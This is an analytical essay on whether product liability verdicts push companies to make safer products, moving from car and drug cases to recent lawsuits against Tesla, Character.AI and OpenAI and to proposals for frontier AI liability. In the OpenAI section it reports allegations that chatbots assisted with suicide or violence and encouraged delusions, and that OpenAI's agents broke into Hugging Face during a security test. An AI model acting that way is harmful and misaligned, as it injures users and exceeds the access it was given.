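The lawsuits concerned trucks from model years 1999 to 2016, so Ford had stopped making the disputed design about six years before the first billion-dollar verdict. The verdicts therefore cannot have caused the design change, though earlier claims, regulation or a routine redesign could have. They could still affect what Ford does about the older trucks. According to Butler Prather, more than three million of these remain on American roads.

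Verdicts can come much later still. In October 2023, a Philadelphia jury awarded $980 million against Mitsubishi over a seat belt, and the judge's additions took the total past $1 billion, according to Faegre Drinker's *Instruction Malfunction* (2026). An appeal court overturned the award in December 2025 because of faulty jury instructions. *Pennsylvania Superior Court Overturns $1 Billion Product Liability Verdict* (Cocchi and Mack, 2026) explains that the car dated from 1992 and the crash from 2017. The verdict therefore came 31 years after the car was made. For a company that can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a dollar due in 31 years costs about five cents today. If the budget of Mitsubishi's engineers had depended only on discounted legal costs, even a certain payment would have given them little financial reason to improve the belt in 1992.

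### Large awards that survived appeal

In 2017, a Ford Mustang modified by another company, Roush, caught fire and exploded. Its owner, Robert Hetsler, was severely burned and lost his hands. A Florida jury awarded him $103 million against Ford in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the award in November 2025. The court explained its reasons the following July, after Ford asked for a written opinion.

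Experts never established what caused the explosion, according to Claims Journal's *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (2026). The trial judge relied on a Florida rule that lets a jury presume a product was defective if it malfunctions during normal use and injures someone. Ford argued that courts had stretched this rule too far. The appeal judges found Ford's arguments too poorly supported to show an error, so they did not decide whether the trial judge had applied the rule correctly. Ford may still ask the Florida Supreme Court to review the case.

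The verdict doesn't identify a particular fault for engineers to correct. Under strict liability, this need not weaken the incentive to be careful, because a company that pays for all fires caused by defects has a reason to look for the defects itself. But Ford had suggested at one point that Hetsler was smoking. If something other than a defect caused the fire, no safeguard against defects would have saved Ford the $103 million.

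Ford also had to pay damages over the stability and roof of its Explorer, a sport utility vehicle. After a crash in 2002, a jury awarded the injured driver and her husband about $361 million. The trial judge cut this to $150 million, and in *Buell-Wilson v. Ford Motor Company* an appeal court cut it again, to $82.6 million. In April 2009, the California Supreme Court dismissed its review. The $55 million in punitive damages that remained appeared to be the largest such award to survive an appeal in the state, according to Horvitz & Levy's *The Largest Punitive Damages Award to Survive Appeal in California?* (2009).

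FindLaw's *A Recent California Appellate Decision* describes another California court that reached different results for the same conduct. The court upheld $290 million in punitive damages against Ford in the *Romo* case, then reversed itself after the US Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *State Farm*.

| Case | Jury's award ($ million) | Trial court's judgment ($ million) | Outcome | Years from injury to outcome |
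|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst (Vioxx) | 253 | 26 | Reversed, nothing owed | 7 |
| Grimshaw (Pinto) | 128 | 6.6 | $6.6 million upheld | 9 |
| Buell-Wilson (Explorer) | 361 | 150 | $82.6 million after another cut | 7 |
| Hill (truck roof) | 1,724 | 1,717 | Cancelled, then a secret settlement | 11 |
| Mills (truck roof) | 2,531 | – | Secret settlement | 3 |
| Hetsler (Mustang) | 103 | 103 | $103 million upheld, further appeal possible | 9 |

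*Amounts exclude interest. The Pinto figures include the award to Gray's family.*

The smallest of the six verdicts led to the largest known payment, so a manager who ranked the cases by the verdicts reported in headlines would have got the order of the known payments wrong.

### What made companies change their products

Ford recalled the parking brakes just two months after a Ford pickup rolled over a child and killed him, according to Claims Journal (2007). In 1998, a jury awarded the family $2.3 million in compensation and $150.8 million in punitive damages, which the trial court later found excessive. The verdict came too late to have prompted the recall, but the death itself, the prospect of more deaths and the threat of lawsuits could all have done so.

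Merck and Ford could each learn of a danger from tests, injuries or complaints well before a jury ruled on it, so a verdict tends to come too late to affect that product. It could still affect the company's next product or what other manufacturers do, but case histories rarely cover those effects.

A verdict sometimes brings a quick response. In California, the city of Santa Monica and local property owners had urged the state for years to separate the lanes of a dangerous coastal highway. In 1983, a jury awarded $2.1 million to the widow of a driver killed there in a head-on crash. Days later, the state transport department announced that it would build a barrier. Gary Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, cites the case as evidence that liability can deter. The department already knew about the danger and had a solution available, so the verdict may have changed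 its priorities.

Car makers seem to have responded in a similar way. Schwartz cites a study by John Graham, who found that verdicts led manufacturers to make some design changes sooner. He did not find that liability had greatly reduced road deaths over 38 years. But only about one in 320 people seriously injured in car accidents brings a serious product liability claim, so the effect of a real improvement in car design could easily be hard to detect among deaths from speeding and drunk driving.

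The cost of defending many claims can also drive a product off the market, even when the company keeps winning. The maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, won almost every lawsuit that blamed the drug for birth defects, but withdrew it because of the legal costs. Schwartz thinks the withdrawal probably harmed the public, since Bendectin was apparently the only effective drug of its kind.

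In other cases, the threat of liability did not lead companies to act promptly on known risks. Eli Lilly promoted its arthritis drug Oraflex in the early 1980s even though it knew of deaths overseas. It withdrew the drug after about fifty Americans had died. Schwartz also describes a company that learned of a design problem in its artificial heart valves but did not redesign them or warn doctors. The valves eventually caused more than 300 deaths.

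Famous cases like these are a biased sample because they are cases where deterrence failed. If a company drops a dangerous drug during testing because it fears lawsuits, nobody is injured and there is no court record of the decision. Large verdicts also become famous more easily than small ones, so liability looks more extreme than it usually is. To learn about decisions that never led to a lawsuit, researchers have to ask the companies.

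### What managers told researchers

For RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983), George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at nine large manufacturers. They concluded that liability influenced product design more than regulation, the market or any other outside pressure. But they called liability's message "extremely vague", because manufacturers learned only that they should be careful or somebody would sue them.

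Schwartz found that the interviews barely support the claim that liability influences companies. The detailed chapters give more weight to regulation and reputation than to liability, and only one of the nine companies appears to have made its designs much safer because of it. He was less troubled that liability gives companies only a vague warning, since even a general warning to be careful should make them take more care. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a vague warning has this effect only while extra care noticeably improves a company's chances in court.

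Later surveys reached many more companies. In 1987, the consulting firm Egon Zehnder telephoned 101 senior executives at the largest publicly held American companies. More than half said the threat of liability had led their companies to add safety features, and more than half said their companies had increased research spending on safety. A fifth said their companies had decided not to introduce a product because of liability. Two-thirds thought product liability lawsuits mainly made companies more careful rather than limiting innovation.

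The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed risk managers at 232 large companies in the same year. Because of liability, about 32 percent had made a product's design safer and 37 percent had improved its labels. In a second survey, the Board asked chief executives separately about responses to liability they had experienced and to liability they only anticipated.

| Response | To liability already experienced | To anticipated liability |
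|---|---|---|
| Improved warnings | 47% | 21% |
| Discontinued product lines | 36% | 11% |
| Improved product safety | 35% | 19% |
| Redesigned products | 33% | 13% |
| Decided against new products | 30% | 9% |

*Conference Board survey of chief executives, as reported by Schwartz.*

In the economic models, companies take precautions before any accident because they anticipate liability. The executives reported every response more often after actual experience of liability than in anticipation of it. This suggests that many companies learn from their own lawsuits instead of calculating the risk in advance. A new industry with few past lawsuits might then underinvest in safety at first, even if its expected liability were high. But responses to actual and anticipated liability are hard to separate, because a company that redesigns a product after one lawsuit is usually trying to avoid the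 next.

Improved warnings were the most common response in both columns. A company that knows only that it should be careful may prefer a precaution that is cheap and easy to show to a jury. Schwartz cautions that some of the new warnings may not have been improvements, because too many warnings can hide the important ones.

Managers also have reasons to give biased answers. Risk managers may exaggerate the value of their own work, as Schwartz points out, while chief executives who want weaker liability laws may exaggerate the harm liability does. The Conference Board's first survey found little harm to business, and Schwartz reports that the Board ran the second largely because the business community was dissatisfied with that result. Only about 270 of the 2,000 chief executives replied. Jones and Hunziker (1994), in *Overview and Perspectives*, note that the two surveys reached opposite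 conclusions about how seriously liability affected American businesses.

One of Schwartz's examples shows why a company's explanation may need checking. The chemical company Monsanto decided not to sell a substitute for asbestos insulation, and presented this as a sensible reaction to an excessive liability system. But the Environmental Protection Agency had identified the substitute as a possible cause of cancer. Schwartz could not determine whether Monsanto's decision deprived the public of a useful product or protected it from a dangerous one.

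### Do managers object to unpredictability or to cost?

None of these surveys asked executives to compare a predictable legal cost with an unpredictable one of the same average size. The closest evidence is a 1994 National Academy of Engineering book in which engineers and executives described how liability affected their work. According to the National Academy Press, the committee that planned the book recognised early on that unpredictability was "a major problem for companies".

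Babcock (1994), in *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry*, gives the most detailed complaint. Babcock, who worked at General Motors, argues that juries decide whether a company is liable but never tell engineers what rule to follow. He imagines six lawsuits over a car model with its fuel tank near the rear. Some plaintiffs argue that the tank should have been on the left side, some that it belonged on the right, and some that either side would have been safe. Each argument wins once and loses once, and he asks what design rule an engineer could learn from these verdicts.

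The verdicts are more useful than he suggests. Every plaintiff objected to a tank near the rear, and the company lost half of the cases. If it would lose only a fifth of its cases with a tank on the side, moving the tank would lower its expected liability, even if juries never explained their verdicts. But if juries condemned side tanks just as often, the move would help only by preventing injuries. An engineer would need results from many lawsuits over both designs to know which is true, and those results would arrive years after the design was finished.

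Babcock adds that liability affects car designers much less than federal safety rules do, because engineers can read those rules before they start work. His employer had an interest in weaker liability, but the claim fits the Pinto's history, since a federal rule applied to new cars before the Grimshaw verdict. Liability can also influence design early. Schwartz cites a newspaper report that Ford's lawyers were unusually involved in preparing the Bronco II, and that their involvement made its design at least slightly safer.

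A single liability payment can also lead managers to fund a particular precaution. The safety director of a supermarket chain told Schwartz that senior managers often rejected costly proposals when the only benefit was customer goodwill, but usually approved a proposal if he could show that it would have prevented a recent liability payment. One payment may be a poor estimate of the average, but it gives people who already want more safety an argument that managers will accept.

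Some of the complaints in the 1994 book are about problems that litigation would cause even if every company knew exactly what it would have to pay. Jones and Hunziker report that one general aviation engineer said staff sometimes spent 20 percent of their time on documents for lawsuits. Car engineers shared the device makers' worry that a redesign could count against the old design in court, and felt unable to discuss safety improvements freely.

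## Lawsuits against AI developers and what the companies did

AI developers have hardly any verdicts to study when deciding what a safeguard is worth, while drug and car makers have decades of them. Most of the lawsuits against AI developers are recent, the companies settled some of the earliest before a jury heard them, and the fullest record so far comes from a case about a car.

### Benavides v. Tesla

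On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Model S crash. The jury ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). If $43 million is 33 percent of the loss, the whole loss was about $130 million.

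Tesla asked the judge to throw out the award, reduce it or order a new trial. It argued that a reckless driver's crash did not show that Tesla was reckless, and that the jury should not have heard about other crashes, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the website CarComplaints. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused and said the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had ignored a limit in Florida law. Business and insurance groups also asked for a reversal, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*. The court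 appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, so Tesla could still owe anything from nothing to $243 million.

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays ($ million) | Payment as a share of the whole loss | Safeguards in the running example ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment cancelled | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Only compensation survives | 43 | 33% | 11.9 |
| Punitive damages cut to three times $43 million | 172 | 132% | 25.8 |
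| Judgment upheld | 243 | 187% | 29.3 |

*Amounts exclude interest. The last column shows what the developer in the running example would spend under strict liability if it paid the same share of the loss after every accident. The best level is 23.0.*

The appeal court could also order a new trial, and a second jury might choose a different figure. Much depends on whether the cap on punitive damages is three times Tesla's own $43 million share of the loss or three times the whole $130 million. A cap based on Tesla's share would be $129 million and would reduce the punitive damages by more than a third, while a cap based on the whole loss would be $390 million and would not reduce them.

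Companies don't pay the same share of the loss after every accident. Courts had dismissed many similar cases against Tesla, and the company had settled others before trial, according to Fortune (2025). Suppose the appeal court upholds the $243 million verdict, and every other crash of this kind costs Tesla either the same amount or nothing. A little over half of such crashes would have to lead to a payment for Tesla to cover the full loss on average. If fewer did, Tesla would pay too little overall, even though the verdict looks excessive in this one case.

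Before the trial, the plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused. Leaving legal fees aside, refusing made financial sense if Tesla thought it had less than a 25 percent chance of having to pay $243 million. If it expected the cap to limit its payment to $172 million, refusing made sense up to a 35 percent chance. The refusal therefore doesn't show that Tesla misjudged the odds, since a company that correctly estimates a 25 percent chance of losing will still lose about one trial in four.

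The verdict came more than six years after the crash. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that delay reduces the present cost of each dollar of damages to about 55 cents. The jury was also judging an older version of the system than the one Tesla was selling by then.

Procedural rulings can also affect Tesla's legal exposure, regardless of how its cars perform. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that buyers who said Tesla had deceived them about whether its cars could drive themselves could no longer sue together in a class action. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Buyers can still sue individually, but few will do so if a lawyer costs more than they could recover.

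A company can also try to change the law. A lobbying firm recently began working for Tesla in Florida on liability for driver-assistance systems, according to 凤凰网. A bill in the state's Senate would have limited manufacturers' liability for these systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances, but it stalled in committee in March 2026. Such lobbying competes with safeguards for money because it can also lower expected liability, though it doesn't prevent crashes as safeguards do.

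### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app that lets people talk with chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. They returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Weeks later, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

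In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims were about its design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

Whether courts treat a chatbot's words as protected speech could matter more to a developer than the size of any award. If they do, the developer may owe nothing for many injuries, however careless it was. If they instead treat the app as a defective product, the developer is liable for choices such as how its chatbots respond to a child who mentions suicide. A developer that thought the two outcomes equally likely would count only half of the liability that its safeguards could prevent.

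Neither question got a final answer in Garcia's case. Fortune (2026) reported that Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, without admitting liability or making the terms public. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement ended the uncertainty for these families and companies, but other developers did not learn how much it cost or what legal rule would apply to them. Judge Conway's decision does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it.

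On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, accusing Character Technologies of leading children to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Families also kept filing lawsuits. In June, Levine (2026) noted in *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* that no court had found a defendant liable in the remaining cases.

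### What the bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

The company said in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. The new owner could then run the same chatbots without owing anything to people who say the chatbots injured them before the sale. Those people would have to claim against the money from the sale.

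In early December, Smirks and Pangs won an auction for the Character.ai app with a bid worth over $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain other assets, for $20 million, according to Character.ai's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

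The cash and Disney's payment total $44.7 million. That would cover 89 percent of the company's debts if they are $50 million, or 45 percent if they are $100 million. People with unsettled injury claims could receive a smaller share, because the costs of the bankruptcy and any secured loans are paid first. The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate it would lose more than $20 million between its filing and 31 December, when it expects to complete the sales.

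This is an example of the judgment-proof problem. A company with $50 million to $100 million in assets and losses of that size has roughly six to twelve months of money left, while the Benavides plaintiffs waited more than four years after filing suit for a verdict. A company that might not exist by the time of a verdict has little financial reason to care whether the award is $40 million or $400 million.

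Google agreed to settle the same suits as Character Technologies, and it can pay far larger sums. If a wealthy partner expects plaintiffs to name it as a defendant, it has a reason to check a start-up's safeguards before making a deal. How strong that reason is depends on how much of the settlement Google paid, which is secret.

Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.ai's bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But the company's court filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also reports that the company blamed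 high development costs.

The published figures support that account. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes the numbers from Koebler's reporting. At that rate of spending, the company would have fallen about $4.2 million short even in its best month for revenue, before legal fees.

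These filings are also an unusually direct statement by an AI company about its legal risk. One of them lists "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" among the reasons the company ran short of cash. It gives no amount for these liabilities, so a creditor or competitor could not use the statement to estimate what a chatbot injury costs. The company also had a reason to mention lawsuits, since blaming outside pressure for its failure is more comfortable than saying its product cost more to run than it earned.

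### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is defending far more cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints from 13 and 14 October 2026 alone. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. A ninth is a proposed class action over children's data. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed the other four in San Francisco for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them.

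The same group had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts, which have combined many of them in coordinated proceeding No. 5431. Florida had sued in June. California sued on 16 November over an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the break-in foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of the chatbot cases by early December 2026.

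The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include chatbots that assisted with violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They also object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

Deception claims affect safety investment differently from negligence claims. Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers and it is not. The developer can lower its risk of a deception claim by improving the chatbot or, at much lower cost, by withdrawing the advertisement. Withdrawing the advertisement would not excuse a careless design under negligence law.

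The states also allege that OpenAI did not keep a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, and that the pledge was part of a false appearance of safety. If courts accept this, developers that have made such promises will have a strong reason to keep them, but those that haven't will have a reason to stay silent or promise something too vague to check.

The states also cite warnings from whistleblowers and internal watchdogs as evidence that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. As in the car and device industries, a company's own safety work can be used against it. A developer that finds and fixes a danger is better placed in court than one that never looked, but one that investigates and does nothing may be in the worst position of all. That risk could discourage testing at companies that doubt they will have the money or time to act on the results.

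The amounts at stake in the state suits are even harder to forecast than a jury's award for one injury. Consumer protection laws often set a penalty for each violation, and the court has to decide what counts as a violation. With a hypothetical penalty of $5,000 per violation, a company would owe $50 million if the court found 10,000 violations, but $5 billion for the same conduct if the court counted each of a million users as a violation.

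Facing suits in many courts at once could make a developer's total cost easier to predict. If each of nine state suits had an even chance of costing OpenAI $100 million or nothing, the average total would be $450 million. The standard deviation of that total would be $150 million if the results were independent, but $450 million if all nine courts decided the same way, because OpenAI would then pay either $900 million or nothing.

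The outcomes of the actual suits are partly linked. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so an argument that persuades one judge may persuade the others. But each court applies its own state's law. Results in the coordinated California cases are likely to be more alike, since a single ruling on whether a chatbot is a product could affect dozens of families.

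### Meta's settlement with the states

The state suits most closely resemble the litigation over teenagers and social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reached a major settlement in August 2026. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits against OpenAI repeat many of the claims against Meta, including false assurances of safety, designs that encourage dependence and the use of children's data without proper consent. They suggest the settlement may have encouraged attorneys general to pursue other technology companies.

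If they are right, OpenAI's expected liability rose because of what Meta agreed to, without any change in how careful OpenAI was. If attorneys general choose their targets mainly by size and fame, that increase does little to encourage investment in safety, because a developer with better safeguards would attract just as many suits.

OpenAI's lawyers can't estimate the cost of a settlement just by taking Meta's and adjusting it for the number of users, because the cases differ. A social media company can argue that other users wrote the harmful posts, whereas a chatbot's developer built the system that produced the words. A family that blames a single conversation may also find it easier to prove what caused an injury than a family that blames years of scrolling.

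States can also ask a court to order changes in a company's conduct. Unlike damages, an order requiring age checks makes the company install them whether it expects future verdicts to be large, small or impossible to predict. But the order covers only the precautions the state thought to ask for.

### When the safety changes came

Character.AI made several safety changes after the first lawsuits, including pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It also appointed a new chief executive in 2025, partly to improve its reputation for safety. Its largest change, announced on 29 October 2025, was to bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

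| Date | Lawsuits | Regulators, lawmakers and the public | Safety changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies and Google | | |
| December 2024 | A second suit over harm to young users | | |
| April 2025 | | Senators question makers of companion chatbots | |
| May 2025 | Most of Garcia's claims survive | | |
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | | |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character Technologies | Parents testify in the Senate; the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry | OpenAI announces and introduces parental controls |
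| October 2025 | | California passes a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces its age limit |
| November 2025 | | | The age limit takes effect |
| December 2025 | | 42 attorneys general write to more than a dozen companies | |
| January 2026 | Garcia and other families settle; Kentucky sues | | |

The age limit came a year after Garcia's suit and five months after the ruling that let it continue. It also came six weeks after a Senate hearing at which a parent testified that a teenage son had begun to harm himself after months of conversations with the company's chatbots (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). California's governor had signed a law 16 days earlier requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Any of these events, or all of them together, could have prompted the change.

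The company said it was responding at least partly to questions from regulators (Fortune, 2025). That is useful evidence, but a company with pending suits has a reason to credit regulators instead of plaintiffs, because saying that a lawsuit had exposed a danger could help the families who were suing. A trade association's lawyer offered another explanation in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, comparing the age limit to the voluntary ratings that film and video-game companies use.

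OpenAI's parental controls followed a lawsuit much more closely. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company on 26 August 2025. OpenAI announced the controls a week later and introduced them before the end of September. A week is very little time to design such a feature, so some of the work had probably begun earlier. The suit may have sped up an existing plan, much as a verdict seems to have done for the highway barrier in Santa Monica. But newspapers covered the death widely on the day the parents sued, which makes it difficult to separate fear of a judgment from fear of bad publicity.

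All these changes came before any jury had awarded damages for an injury caused by a chatbot, so they can't have been responses to the size or variability of verdicts. The companies acted when they were close to their most uncertain about the law, which counts against the idea that unpredictable liability leaves developers with no reason to act. The timing doesn't show that uncertainty made them more careful, since they might have acted sooner or done more if they had known that courts would hold them liable.

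Character.AI's age limit also fits poorly with the simplest model of a judgment-proof company. In 2025, the company was spending about $10 million a month on computing alone, roughly twice its best monthly revenue, yet it gave up conversations with some of its keenest users. Regulators can act faster than juries, which may explain why a company short of money responded to them. Or the owners may have hoped to sell the business or raise more money, and a reputation for harming children would have lowered its value.

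A better test would compare companies that had injury suits pending with those that did not. In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general asked more than a dozen companies at the same time for stronger safeguards. Researchers could record what each company changed over the following year and check whether the ones being sued did more than the rest. They would still have to account for plaintiffs tending to sue the companies whose products have the most users or have done the most visible harm.

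The announcements give little evidence of whether injuries fell. An age limit protects children only if the company can tell who is a child, and Character.AI introduced its new age-checking system at the same time as the limit. The app has roughly 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2 million belong to minors, The News International reports. In the dispute over the company's sale, 42 attorneys general have objected to an unrestricted transfer of users' conversations. The company says no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. The age limit also does not change the conversations available to adults, although several complaints against OpenAI concern delusions and medical advice, which are dangerous at any age.

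## Arguments and proposals about liability for frontier AI

Most of the pending injury suits concern harm to one person or one family. Writers on frontier AI also consider larger harms, such as a model helping terrorists build a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. They disagree about whether the prospect of lawsuits can make developers invest enough in preventing such harms, and about how much the unpredictability of courts matters.

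### Why frontier AI may be different

Developers don't yet know what courts will count as reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models. A company usually escapes liability for a criminal's misuse of its product if it could not have foreseen the misuse, but judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. American states already differ on whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and they could also differ on AI.

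Industry practice gives developers some guidance, because courts treat a failure to follow it as evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that even voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, therefore have legal force. But following common practice may not be enough. In a 1932 case the paper cites, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Developers can therefore estimate the lowest standard a court might apply more easily than the highest.

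Developers also have few past cases to learn from. Most viable claims settle, so judges add to the law slowly, and each new verdict strongly affects what companies expect. Suppose a developer knows of four payments averaging $100 million, and a fifth comes to $600 million. Its estimate of the average doubles to $200 million, and in the running example its spending on safeguards rises from $16.1 million to $23.0 million. If it had known of 400 payments with the same average, the new one would have raised its estimate only to about $101 million. With so few cases, even a risk-neutral developer's safety budget could change sharply after each verdict.

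The harm from frontier AI could also exceed any company's assets. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in such cases, because a developer that expects to lose everything in a catastrophe can still improve its odds in court by being careful. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among safety regimes to prevent a catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in harm.

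| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Cost of regime plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

*Amounts in $ million. The first three columns are Ramakrishnan's figures, and the last two follow from them.*

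Society would want the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, if the advanced regime is certain to satisfy a court, the developer chooses it, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. It would make the same choice as long as its chance of losing in court was below 40 percent. This advantage depends on juries noticing the extra care. If they decided by coin flip, the basic regime would again be the cheapest.

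This developer would not buy the comprehensive regime under any version of negligence, because even a guaranteed win in court isn't worth $200 million to a company that can lose only $5 billion. For the regime to be worth buying, the developer would need more than $30 billion in assets under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability. In this example, the developer's wealth matters more than the choice between the two rules.

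Finally, developers replace their models within months, while a lawsuit can take years or even decades, so the jury may be judging a system that is no longer used. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that has already caused a ruinous harm has less to lose from causing another, so it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and slow courts give a company more time to do it.

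The law professor Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that companies respond to the liability they expect, so a legislature can strengthen their incentive to invest in safety by settling the liability rules before anyone is injured. That would help because courts are slow to set precedents, but a company close to bankruptcy could still take the risk of causing harm.

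### Would developers avoid looking for dangers?

Ramakrishnan's most distinctive argument is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find can help plaintiffs. He accepts that this happens in every industry, but it worries him more in frontier AI because developers have most of the expertise and some of the gravest risks, such as a model escaping human control, are still poorly understood. The public therefore depends on developers to do the research that liability discourages.

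The argument holds even if courts are predictable. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a certain flaw, and the flaw would have a 10 percent chance of causing a $200 million accident. A test that would detect the flaw costs $0.5 million, and fixing it would cost $4 million. Testing for the flaw, and fixing it if the test finds it, costs $1.3 million on average and prevents $4 million of expected harm.

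A developer that tests and finds the flaw will fix it, because a court would almost certainly hold it liable for ignoring a known danger. But if courts would hold a developer that didn't test liable only 30 percent of the time, not testing costs $1.2 million on average, and the developer skips the test. It would test only if that chance of liability were above 32.5 percent. If the developer is risk-neutral, only the average chance affects its decision, however much juries vary around it.

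Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite, that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation can greatly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. They also point to aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout a product's life. These examples support voluntary testing less strongly, because regulators in both industries require records, so a company can't easily gain by keeping none. An AI developer free to choose might keep records of tests its model passed and avoid running tests it might fail.

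Legislatures could give developers a stronger incentive to look for harms. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose a harm, or that don't hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had failed to hire such evaluators. He also suggests penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable competitor used. That rule would make the standard of care easier to predict, because a company could learn much of what it had to do by studying its competitors.

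Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging.

### Rules written by judges and juries

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) objects that lawsuits would let people with no particular expertise write the first real safety standards for AI. Chance would decide both who served on the jury and which questions reached court, since each case depends on its own facts. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by far more than a month in their competition with China.

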